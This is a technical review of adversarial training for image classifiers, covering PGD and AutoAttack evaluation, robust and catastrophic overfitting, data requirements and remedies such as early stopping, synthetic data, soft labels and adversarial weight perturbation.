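# Overfitting and data requirements of adversarial training, and whether input pre-processing can reduce them

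## How adversarial training works and how its success is measured

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model, usually an image classifier, to resist small hostile changes in its input. An algorithm called an attack automatically searches for the most damaging small change to each labelled training image and alters the image accordingly. The classifier then learns to give the altered image its original label. The method dates from the mid-2010s, and most image classifiers that have withstood independent attacks were trained with methods derived from it.

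Adversarially trained models overfit more than ordinary ones, and the best results on a benchmark with 50,000 training images have needed hundreds of millions of additional synthetic images. One proposed way to reduce the need for data is a pre-processor, a transformation such as filtering or denoising that cleans up every input before the classifier receives it. Whether a pre-processor can substitute for training data depends on what adversarial training does, what counts as data, and how one measures success.

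### The attack and the training objective

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a model misclassifies it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define it as follows. Take an image $x$ that a classifier $g$ correctly puts in class $c$, where $g_k$ is the score for class $k$. A second image $z$ is an adversarial example if

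$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad d(x,z) \le \epsilon, \qquad z \text{ is a valid image.}$$

The distance $d$ is most often the largest change to any single colour value (the $\ell_\infty$ norm), and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation limit. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and the usual limit for small colour photographs is 8/255, so the attacker may change every value in the image by up to eight levels. The limit is meant to be small enough that the correct label should stay the same.

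Most of this literature assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the model's architecture and weights and can therefore compute the gradient of its loss with respect to each pixel. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. White-box attacks can sharply reduce an ordinary network's accuracy. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network on handwritten digits to 99.2% accuracy, and a single gradient step with a generous perturbation limit reduced that to 6.4%.

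The same paper put adversarial training in the form that nearly everyone now uses. For $n$ training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, model weights $\theta$ and loss $L$, the trainer solves

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i).$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and finds the perturbation $\delta_i$ that makes the loss on image $i$ as large as possible. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights to make this worst-case loss small. Mądry and colleagues wrote the objective as an average over all images the model might encounter, but in practice training can only average over the $n$ images in the training set. The questions about overfitting and data requirements come from the difference between these two averages.

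Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting from a random point within the limit, PGD repeats the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$, the projection, pulls any value that has strayed too far back to the nearest permitted one. Here is one step for three pixel values, with $\epsilon$ = 8/255 and $\alpha$ = 2/255, in units of 1/255:

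| Original value | Perturbation so far | Sign of gradient | After a step of 2 | After projection | New pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +7 | + | +9 | +8 | 108 |
| 200 | −3 | − | −5 | −5 | 195 |
| 254 | +1 | + | +3 | +1 | 255 |

The first pixel hits the perturbation limit. The second has room to move the full two levels. The third is well inside the limit but cannot go above the maximum brightness of 255. Each step uses only the sign of the gradient, so a pixel with a tiny influence on the loss moves as far as one with a large influence. Ten steps cover up to 20 levels, enough to cross the whole permitted range of 16.

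The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of the full size $\epsilon$, so it needs less computation than PGD. Mądry and colleagues found that at large perturbation limits, networks trained against FGSM learned to handle its perturbations but had no resistance to PGD. PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst case either, since the loss has many separate peaks, but experiments suggest it comes close. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images, the peaks it reached had nearly the same height, with no outliers.

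For the outer problem, the trainer replaces each image with its perturbed version and takes an ordinary gradient step on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, but in practice the adversarial training loss falls steadily.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits a model's errors under attack into images it misclassifies even without an attack and images it classifies correctly but that lie within $\epsilon$ of a decision boundary. Its method, TRADES, therefore combines the ordinary loss on the clean image with a penalty for any difference between the model's outputs on the clean and perturbed images. An adjustable weight sets the balance between the two terms.

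### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack, and robust error is the remainder. Robust accuracy depends a good deal on the attack. One colour-photograph model from Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against PGD with seven steps (the attack used in training) and 45.8% against PGD with twenty. Croce and Hein later ran a stronger set of attacks on a model from the same group and measured a robust accuracy of 44.04%.

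Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on the true value, so trying further attacks can only lower it. A successful adversarial example proves that the model fails on that image, but a failed search doesn't prove that the model is robust there, because a better search might have succeeded. Computing the exact value is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020, *RobustBench*). Certification methods give lower bounds, but these are often very loose.

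AutoAttack, the stronger set of attacks just mentioned, is Croce and Hein's attempt to make the upper bound tight without any tuning by hand. It has four parts:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and maximises the usual cross-entropy loss;
- the same algorithm with a loss built on the gap between the scores of the correct class and a wrong one, rescaled so that multiplying all the scores by a constant changes nothing;
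- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's decision;
- Square Attack, a black-box random search that uses no gradients at all.

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. Several attacks are needed because a model can resist one and fail against another. One model in Croce and Hein's tests had 89.48% accuracy against the attack using cross-entropy loss but 0.00% against the version using a rescaled loss. Across 49 published models without random components, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper had reported in all but one case, and by more than ten percentage points in 13 cases. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and do not claim that it is definitive.

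RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, and it also records any lower accuracy found with another attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that RobustBench's main track held 98 models as of July 2026, published between 2018 and 2024. The most robust model has 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.28% under attack. Ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on the same clean images, about six points higher.

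Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of model from the leaderboard: those whose gradients are zero (rounding the input to a few levels has this effect), those with random components, and those that run an optimisation loop on each input. They reason that these features usually make standard attacks fail without making the model much more robust. The first exclusion covers pre-processing by thresholding, and the second covers adding random noise. Testing whether these defences work requires an adaptive attack, which is designed around the particular defence. For example, the attack can average gradients over many random draws (expectation over transformation, EoT) or replace the step that blocks gradients with a smooth substitute (backward pass differentiable approximation, BPDA).

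Clean and robust error can each be measured on the training images or on test images not used in training. The generalisation gap is the difference between training and test error, and it can be wide. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that late in adversarial training, the robust test error rises while the robust training error keeps falling, which they named robust overfitting. Sample complexity is the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given test error. A learner with a high sample complexity and a fixed training set will show a large gap.

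### The benchmark images

Most of the evidence comes from three datasets of small images. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes one of them, CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 colour photographs for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes such as cat, truck and ship. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 colour values, and comes from a much larger collection, 80 Million Tiny Images. The main track of RobustBench uses CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, and robust accuracy here refers to accuracy in that setting unless another is named.

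MNIST is older and much easier than CIFAR-10. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, provides 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, centred and scaled to a uniform size. The usual perturbation limit is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 76 of 255 grey levels. Even so, the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues kept 89.3% accuracy under their strongest attack, nearly twice the figure for CIFAR-10, so a defence that works on MNIST may well not work on photographs.

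SVHN (Street View House Numbers) lies somewhere between the two. It also consists of digits, but they are cropped from colour photographs of buildings. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 73,257 training images, 26,032 test images and 531,131 "extra" labelled images. Such a large reserve of real labelled images is unusual, and it makes SVHN convenient for studying the effect of more data.

### What a training step costs

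Adversarial training needs a new attack each time it shows the model an image, because the weights have changed since the last time. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured the computation in forward passes, where one forward pass means running the network once on an image.

An ordinary training step takes about as much compute as three forward passes, one for the forward pass itself and about two for the backward pass that computes the gradient of the weights. A PGD step takes about two, because its backward pass computes the gradient only for the image and not for the weights. Ten PGD steps therefore take about 20. TRADES adds one forward pass on the clean image before the attack, two for its loss (clean and perturbed), and a backward pass over both, equivalent to about four. The total is about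 27, or nine times the compute of an ordinary step. Plain PGD training would take about 23, a little under eight times as much as an ordinary step. The ten attack steps account for most of the compute in both methods.

### Four things called "data"

Claims about how much data adversarial training needs are hard to compare because "data" can refer to at least four quantities. The most basic is the number of labelled real images, which is 50,000 for CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes collecting extra data from generating it. Collected images are typically unlabelled real photographs, so another classifier has to guess their labels before they can be used for training. Generated images now come mostly from diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step.

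The generator that produces synthetic images has usually learned from the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, so its images arguably add no new information. RobustBench follows this view and ticks its "extra data" column only for models that used additional real images. A model can therefore be listed as trained without extra data even if it has seen millions of synthetic images that are not in CIFAR-10.

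The fourth quantity is presentations, the total number of times training shows the model an image, including repeats. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their strongest model, which reached 73.71% robust accuracy, on 300 million unique synthetic images, with about 500 million presentations in total. They mixed in one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven synthetic ones. If that ratio held throughout the run, about 62 million presentations were of real images, and each of the 50,000 real images appeared about 1,250 times.

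An "epoch" normally means one full pass through the training set, but in this literature it usually means 50,000 presentations, the size of the original CIFAR-10 training set, regardless of how many synthetic images are added. Five million presentations are therefore 100 epochs, even if no image appears twice, and the 500 million above are 10,000 epochs.

These quantities require different resources. Real images must be collected and labelled. Unique synthetic images must be generated and stored, and they require a generator good enough to be worth sampling from. Presentations require computation, at the ninefold rate. A technique might reduce only one of these quantities, so "needs less data" is ambiguous unless the quantity is specified.

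### The question for pre-processors

A pre-processor is a transformation $T$ that changes every input before it reaches the classifier, at test time and sometimes in training. The defended system computes $f(T(x))$ instead of $f(x)$. The perturbation limit still applies to the original image, so the attacker changes $x$ and the classifier receives $T(x+\delta)$. If training also uses $T$, the inner problem is to maximise $L(\theta, T(x_i+\delta_i), y_i)$ over the same range of $\delta_i$.

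Thresholding, which turns every value below 128 black and every other value white, shows how pre-processing might help. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most eight levels, a pixel at 100 stays black and a pixel at 200 stays white. When an image contains only such pixels, the attack doesn't change the classifier's input, so the classifier needs no examples to learn to resist it. But a change of only three levels turns a pixel at 125 from black to white. Thresholding also discards most of the information in a photograph, which may reduce clean accuracy.

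The data requirement is the smallest number of training images needed to reach a target robust accuracy with a given training method and attack. Few experiments directly measure whether adding $T$ lowers that number, since this means training many models on sets of different sizes. Far more often, researchers keep the training set fixed and report that adding $T$ raised robust accuracy. This is indirect evidence that $T$ reduces the number of images needed, provided that the model without $T$ could have made the same gain with more images and that the attack on the model with $T$ took full account of $T$.

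## Robust overfitting: what happens during training

Training an ordinary image classifier for too long is rarely a problem. Deep networks can reach zero training error, in effect memorising the training set, and their test error usually still keeps falling. Adversarial training, however, leads to robust overfitting, as Rice and colleagues showed by tracking robust error throughout training.

### The learning curve

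A Wide ResNet, a standard image-recognition network, was trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, using ten-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, started at 0.1 and dropped to a tenth of its previous value at epochs 100 and 150.

Training looked normal until the first drop. Shortly after it, robust test error reached its lowest point, 43.2%. It then climbed, averaging 51.4% over the last five epochs, while robust training error kept falling. The second half of the run took as much computation as the first and left robust test error 8.2 points above its lowest point. Testing used the same kind of ten-step PGD attack as training, so an unfamiliar attack can't explain the rise.

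Clean test error instead fell slightly, from 13.9% at the most robust checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) to 13.4% at the end of training, so robust overfitting would not have been visible from clean accuracy alone.

The same thing happened on three other datasets, including CIFAR-100, which has small photographs like those in CIFAR-10 but in 100 classes, and ImageNet, which has much larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

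| Dataset | Perturbation limit | Best robust test error | Final robust test error | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |

For the ImageNet figure, the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size. Rice and colleagues continued training a model that another group had released, rather than training one from scratch. Its robust error fluctuated widely (the final figure has a standard deviation of almost nine points), and its clean error also rose, from 37.0% to 50.5%, so the model was getting worse at classification in general.

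Robust overfitting also appeared when the limit applied to the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation (the $\ell_2$ norm) instead of the largest change to any one colour value, but the rise was only 1.2 points on SVHN and 2.7 on CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-10, the error turns upward soon after the learning rate drops, even when the drop is gradual. Rice and colleagues tried several gentler schedules, including a linear decline and a cosine curve. The error curves became smoother but still turned upward, and the best checkpoint was always worse than with the abrupt drop. On SVHN, where training began at a learning rate of 0.01, the error started rising before any drop. A low learning rate seems to matter more than the drop itself.

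### Early stopping

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the best point in the run. Choosing that point by test error would leak information from the test set, so Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the 50,000 training images (2%) as a validation set and kept the checkpoint with the lowest robust error on those images. With a smaller network, a ResNet-18, this checkpoint had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint chosen using the test set. Early stopping therefore recovers nearly all of the robustness lost to overfitting, though the validation images can't be used for training.

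This changed how people read earlier results. The apparent advantage of TRADES over plain PGD training had come from comparing a model stopped early with one trained to the end. TRADES had reported a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which many took as a substantial advance. The released code stops at epoch 76, one epoch after its learning rate first drops, so the published result already included early stopping. When Rice and colleagues ran the code until training converged, its robust error rose from 44.1% at the best checkpoint to 50.6% at the end. Plain PGD training, stopped at its own best checkpoint and tested with the same architecture and 20-step attack, reached 42.3%.

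The same problem can affect tests of a pre-processor. If the model without the pre-processor trains to the end and the model with it stops early, the pre-processor can appear to gain about eight points on CIFAR-10 even if it has no effect. A fair comparison requires choosing both checkpoints in the same way.

### Other remedies

Rice and colleagues then tested the standard remedies for overfitting, tuning the strength of each. Weight penalties discourage large weights by penalizing either their absolute values ($\ell_1$) or their squares ($\ell_2$). Cutout blanks out a random patch of each training image, and mixup blends pairs of images along with their labels. Semi-supervised training added 500,000 photographs from the Tiny Images collection, with labels predicted by an ordinary classifier. All these runs used the ResNet-18.

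| Method | Best robust test error | Final robust test error | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on validation images | 46.7% | 46.9% | 0.2 |
| $\ell_1$ penalty | 48.6% | 53.0% | 4.4 |
| $\ell_2$ penalty | 46.4% | 55.2% | 8.8 |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% | 2.1 |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% | 2.8 |
| 500,000 pseudo-labelled images | 40.2% | 47.1% | 6.9 |

The paper's main table misprints the $\ell_2$ difference as 55.2, which is the final error. The appendix gives the correct difference, 8.8, but lists a final error of 51.4%, which is inconsistent with that difference.

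Without early stopping, none of the penalties or augmentations did as well as early stopping alone. Weak versions left the overfitting in place. Strong weight penalties closed the gap between training and test error, but only by making the model fit the training images badly too. Mixup came closest to stopping the late rise in robust test error, but its clean error ended at 23.3%, compared with 18.2% for early stopping. The best checkpoints from these runs beat the best early-stopping checkpoint by at most 0.4 points.

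The extra photographs were the exception, lowering the best robust error by 6.5 points. The 6.9-point difference in the last row is misleading because this model didn't overfit in the same way. Late in training, its error varied by almost ten points with no clear upward trend, so early stopping was still useful for catching a good epoch. Each training batch was half CIFAR-10 and half new photographs, so an epoch took twice the usual computation. The new images are still the most likely cause of the gain, because none of the other methods added any and training longer on the old images makes robust error worse.

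### Larger networks and longer training

Making a network larger lets it fit the training set more closely, as does training it for longer, but in ordinary training the larger size does not always increase test error. As networks get larger, the error often first falls, then rises as they become just able to fit the training data, then falls again, a pattern called double descent. Very large networks can therefore do better than medium-sized ones even though both fit the training set perfectly.

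Rice and colleagues trained Wide ResNets of different widths and found that this also holds under attack. Doubling the usual width reduced the best robust error from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final error from 51.4% to 48.8%. But every network ended training less robust than its best checkpoint, and the fully trained double-width network was less robust than the standard one stopped early.

Network size and training time therefore have separate effects. A larger network can represent robust distinctions that a smaller one can't. Lee and Chung (2026) give some evidence for this in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*. They trained 60 models of each architecture with several methods and counted the CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 misclassified under attack, even at their most robust checkpoints. There were 5,217 such images for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for a large Wide ResNet. Longer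 training adds no capacity but makes the network fit its training images more closely. In Rice and colleagues' runs, the most robust checkpoint always had a higher robust training error than the final one. Double descent explains why a larger network can help, but not why robust test error rises late in training.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Models trained on one-step attacks such as FGSM are prone to a different failure with a similar name, catastrophic overfitting. The model may suddenly lose nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks while still resisting the one-step attack it trains on. One-step attacks are attractive because they need less compute. Counted as in the previous section, a training step takes about 5 forward passes with FGSM, compared with about 23 with ten-step PGD.

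Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, reports a CIFAR-10 run in which accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. Pan repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Over the same interval, the direction of the one-step attack used in training, which had closely matched that of PGD, became unrelated to it. The one-step attack no longer produced damaging changes, so the model was in effect training on clean images.

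The training loss barely changes when robustness collapses. Pan moved the weights along a straight line from a running average of their recent values, which was still robust, to the collapsed model. The loss varied by at most 7.5% along the way, while robustness fell by about three quarters, so ordinary training does little to move the weights back. Pan instead resets them to the running average whenever PGD accuracy on validation images drops sharply. The reset reduced the share of CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed from half to none, and the underlying training method with the reset reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack.

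Other researchers have tried to prevent the collapse by changing the attack or the loss. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) surveys many such methods, including random starting points, stronger noise, adaptive step sizes and penalties that keep the gradients consistent around each image.

Rice and colleagues distinguish catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting by attacking the model on its training images. After catastrophic overfitting, the model fails against a stronger attack even on those images. Robust overfitting doesn't show up in this test, because the model still resists the training attack on those images and fails only on new ones. Avoiding catastrophic overfitting doesn't prevent robust overfitting. With a smaller FGSM step, their model never collapsed, but its robust test error still rose from 53.7% to 59.8%.

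Catastrophic overfitting also makes weak tests unreliable. After the collapse, Pan measured 86% accuracy under three-step PGD, higher than before, but ten-step PGD broke the model. This is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead the attack, so the model appears more robust than it is.

### How it depends on the perturbation limit

The late decline in robust accuracy should fade as the perturbation limit shrinks, because adversarial training with a limit of zero is ordinary training. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) found this pattern on CIFAR-10 in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*. The decline was mild at a limit of 2/255 and grew more severe up to 8/255.

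Above 8/255, the decline gets smaller again in percentage points but stays roughly level as a share of peak robust accuracy. Robust accuracy fell from 47.8% at the best checkpoint to 42.5% at the last for a limit of 8/255, from 38.7% to 34.1% for 12/255, and from 31.3% to 28.1% for 16/255. These are losses of 5.3, 4.6 and 3.2 percentage points. Models trained with larger limits also have less robustness to lose, so the same losses are 11%, 12% and 10% of the peak.

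### Whether current methods still overfit

Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, does not seem to be enough to prevent robust overfitting. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) tested Muon, a recent alternative to the standard optimisers. By epochs 10 to 15, Muon had reached about 40–44% accuracy against attacks under several norms combined, while the usual optimiser was still at 25–35%, but several Muon runs overfitted later. Defining the attack more broadly does not remove the problem either. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) reports the same late overfitting in a variant of adversarial training that guards against shifts in the whole data distribution instead of perturbing each image separately.

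Distillation gives mixed results. In this method, a student model learns to match the output probabilities of a robust teacher instead of fitting only the correct label. Lee and Chung compared two teachers across five distillation methods. Between its peak and the end of training, the student's robust accuracy fell by an average of 0.53 points with one teacher and 7.23 points with the other, and the larger drop was about the same as in plain adversarial training. The harmful teacher was a robust model trained on 100 million synthetic images, so plentiful data for the teacher did not protect the student. The main difference was that the harmful teacher was more confident about the training images that the student could not learn to classify robustly.

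Training directly on synthetic images has a much more consistent effect. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, trained a Wide ResNet for 400 epochs with different numbers of generated images. Without generated images, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 54.37% at the best checkpoint to 45.29% at the last. The drop shrank to 5.43 points with 100,000 generated images and 0.80 points with 200,000, and it disappeared with 500,000. Every run processed about 20 million images, counting repeats, so the improvement came from more varied images, not more computation.

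Longer training then becomes useful again. In a second set of runs, using 20 million generated images, Wang and colleagues raised the final accuracy from 63.84% after 400 epochs to 67.30% after 2,400. Without generated images, going from 400 to 800 epochs slightly lowered even the best accuracy reached during training. Repetition of the real photographs can't be the only cause of the late decline. In the 2,400-epoch run, one in five images shown to the model was real, so it saw each CIFAR-10 photograph about 480 times with no late decline. The model trained on those photographs alone was already past its best accuracy after seeing each one about 86 times.

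In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) call this use of synthetic data arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting. Their strongest CIFAR-10 model trained with 50 million synthetic images for 2,000 epochs, ten times as many as in Rice and colleagues' run, and reached 72.03% accuracy under AutoAttack. Early stopping remains standard practice for models limited to the original 50,000 images.

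## Why adversarially trained models overfit

Early stopping avoids the late decline in robust accuracy and extra images remove it, but neither shows why it happens. Researchers have proposed several causes, most with a remedy. A remedy can shrink the late drop, which is the difference in robust accuracy between the best and last checkpoints, or raise the best checkpoint's robust accuracy. Only the second gives a more robust model than early stopping does. Unless stated otherwise, the experiments below use CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Most use a ResNet-18 or a close variant, and some use larger Wide ResNets.

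### Memorising the training images

The usual cross-entropy loss on an image is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct class. Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) examined how this loss varies across attacked training images in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*. At small perturbation limits, where they saw no robust overfitting, most attacked images had a small loss. At large limits, the losses varied widely. Robust overfitting could therefore come from either the hard images that only a strong attack produces or the easy images that even a strong attack no longer affects much.

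They tested both possibilities by removing images from training. Removing small-loss images from the start of training prevented the decline, but removing large-loss images at epoch 100, just before the decline normally begins, did not. Most of the harm came from images whose loss became small only after epoch 100, rather than from those whose loss was small all along. This contradicts *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2022), which attributed overfitting to large-loss images.

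The experiment drops each image once its loss is small, which works like early stopping applied image by image. This should help under almost any theory in which fitting the training set too closely is harmful, so the result does little to distinguish between those theories. It also doesn't explain why fitting these images is harmful.

Discarding small-loss images wastes data, so Yu and colleagues kept them and raised their loss whenever it fell below 1.5. A loss of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of about 22% for the correct class, so "small-loss" includes images on which the model is far from confident. One version scales the loss back up to 1.5. It reached 56.90% accuracy under 20-step PGD and lost only 0.03 points by the end of training, but its best accuracy under AutoAttack was 28.12%, compared with 47.99% for plain adversarial training. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a known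 weakness of loss scaling and say they built this version only to test what causes overfitting. A second version perturbs the network's weights to raise the loss on the same images, and its gains persist under AutoAttack.

Lee and Chung give a more detailed account of memorisation, based on the training images that all their ResNet-18 models misclassified under attack. They analyse a simplified two-layer network whose inputs contain one patch of signal and several patches of random noise. The network can represent the signal in most images but not in a few "unlearnable" ones. Training then goes as follows:

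1. The network learns the signal it can represent, and the loss on most images becomes small.
2. Those images now contribute almost no gradient, so the unlearnable ones drive the remaining updates.
3. The network cannot use their signal, so it lowers their loss by fitting the noise in each individual image.
4. An attacker can add the memorised noise pattern to a new image and overpower the signal the network did learn.

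Lee and Chung prove that, in this setting, robust test error tends to zero when every image is learnable but stays at about one half or higher when even a small share is unlearnable. They also built CIFAR-10 training sets from images that all these models classified correctly, then replaced up to 20% of them with unlearnable ones. Robust test accuracy fell further as the share of unlearnable images grew.

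This also explains why some robust teachers fail in adversarial distillation. A teacher that is confident about an unlearnable image pushes the student to memorise it, much as the original label would, whereas an uncertain teacher adds little pressure to do so. On these images, the harmful teacher in the previous section had an average entropy (a measure of uncertainty, at most 2.30 for ten classes) of 0.059, compared with 1.882 for the helpful one. Their students' final AutoAttack accuracies averaged 40.68% and 50.59%, respectively. The harmful teacher is a competent classifier, but it can use features that the smaller student cannot represent. Across a range of public models, teachers with higher robust accuracy tended to have students with lower robust accuracy.

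The two accounts of memorisation may describe the same images at different times, with a large loss at epoch 100 and a small one after the network has memorised them. That would fit Yu and colleagues' finding about images that become easy late. It is harder to reconcile with their finding that removing large-loss images at epoch 100 did not help, unless many of the unlearnable images fell outside the ranges they removed. The number of unlearnable images also does not determine the size of the decline on its own. A large Wide ResNet has fewer than a third as many of them as a ResNet-18, yet in Yu and colleagues' runs the same architecture lost 6.04 points under AutoAttack late in training, while the ResNet-18 lost 5.91.

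### Labels that no longer fit the image

Adversarial training gives each perturbed image the label of the original. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) argues that this label is sometimes wrong. A perturbation can make a cat look slightly more like a dog, so the correct label becomes, say, 90% cat and 10% dog. Labelling every such image "cat" is then like having 10% of the labels wrong, and networks that fit wrong labels generalise worse.

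Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the share of wrong labels, $p_e$, that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$p_e \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L} \;-\; \frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

Here $q$ is the average true probability of the assigned labels on the clean images, $L$ bounds how fast the true class probability changes as the image changes, $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ bound its curvature, and $N$ is the number of images. For small perturbation limits, the first term makes the bound grow with $\epsilon$ and with the ambiguity of the original images. This matches the observations that the late decline fades at small perturbation limits and when training uses only images that are easy to label. The theorem depends on curvature conditions that are hard to check for real photographs.

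The most direct evidence comes from an experiment with fixed adversarial perturbations. Dong and colleagues used an already robust classifier to perturb 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, then gave a Wide ResNet ordinary training on the perturbed images. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, test error rose late in training. It did not rise when the network was trained on the original images, or on images with Gaussian noise at a much larger scale of 80/255. Adversarial perturbations therefore cause overfitting even when they are fixed, and their size alone does not explain it. However, the experiment used twice the usual perturbation limit and a tenth of the full training set.

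Label noise could also explain why robust test error rises while clean test error keeps falling. A network that memorises a wrongly labelled image creates a small region of the wrong class around it. Few clean test images fall in that region, but an attacker can push nearby ones into it. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) shows this on a simple two-class problem, where adding random labels increased adversarial error sharply and clean test error much more slowly.

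*Does Order Matter* (More, Das et al., 2026) proves a related result for squared loss. If a function fits noisy training labels perfectly, its robust test loss exceeds its robust training loss by at least $\sigma^2 - (L\rho)^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the labels, $L$ is the function's maximum rate of change and $\rho$ is the perturbation limit. This supports the link between fitting noise and a robust generalisation gap. But the bound is largest when $\rho$ is zero, so it can't explain why adversarial training overfits more than ordinary training.

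In ordinary training with many wrong labels, test error can fall, rise and then fall again as training continues. This is a form of double descent that depends on training time instead of network size. If label noise also causes robust overfitting, adversarial training could show the same pattern. Rice and colleagues had treated double descent and robust overfitting as separate phenomena. Dong and colleagues trained for far longer, at a fixed learning rate, and found that the robust test error of a fairly large Wide ResNet started to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. A medium-sized network's error rose without falling again, and a small network never overfitted.

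One remedy replaces each hard label with a soft one, a set of class probabilities from a model adversarially trained beforehand. The method softens these probabilities and mixes them with the original label, using the amounts of softening and mixing that best fit a validation set. This cut the late drop in accuracy under AutoAttack from 5.93 points to 0.25, compared with 2.43 for self-distillation with fixed settings. It also avoids most of the loss in clean accuracy from early stopping. In plain adversarial training, the most robust checkpoint had 82.67% clean accuracy and the last had 84.91%, so stopping early lost more than two points. With the adjusted soft labels, the most robust checkpoint had 84.26%.

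Soft labels reduce overfitting, but this is weak evidence that label noise causes it, because soft labels also discourage memorisation. Direct evidence would require the true class probabilities of perturbed photographs, which are not available for CIFAR-10.

### Sharp minima

Training brings a network to a minimum of its training loss, which can be flat or sharp. Small changes to the weights barely affect the loss in a flat minimum but raise it quickly in a sharp one. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, measured sharpness by moving the weights in random directions and attacking the images again at each point. Earlier studies had reused attacks made for the original weights, which underestimates the loss, and had found no clear connection between sharpness and robust generalisation.

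Sharpness measured with fresh attacks closely followed the robust generalisation gap. The loss surface stayed flat until the best checkpoint, at epoch 103, and then grew sharper as the gap widened. By epoch 200 the model had 84% robust accuracy on training images and 43% on test images. TRADES, early stopping and training with extra unlabelled images all gave flatter minima and smaller gaps than plain adversarial training.

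Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) seeks out flat minima directly. After attacking the images, it makes a small change $v$ to the weights that raises the loss on the whole batch. It then computes the update at the perturbed weights and removes $v$ again:

$$\min_w \max_{v}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(w+v,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i), \qquad \|v_l\|\le\gamma\|w_l\| \text{ in each layer } l.$$

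A value of 0.005 for $\gamma$, or half a percent of each layer's weight size, was enough to flatten the loss surface. Random changes had to be about as large as the weights to flatten it as much, and changes of that size made the network hard to train. AWP adds only about 8% to training time, and it both improves the best checkpoint and reduces the drop late in training.

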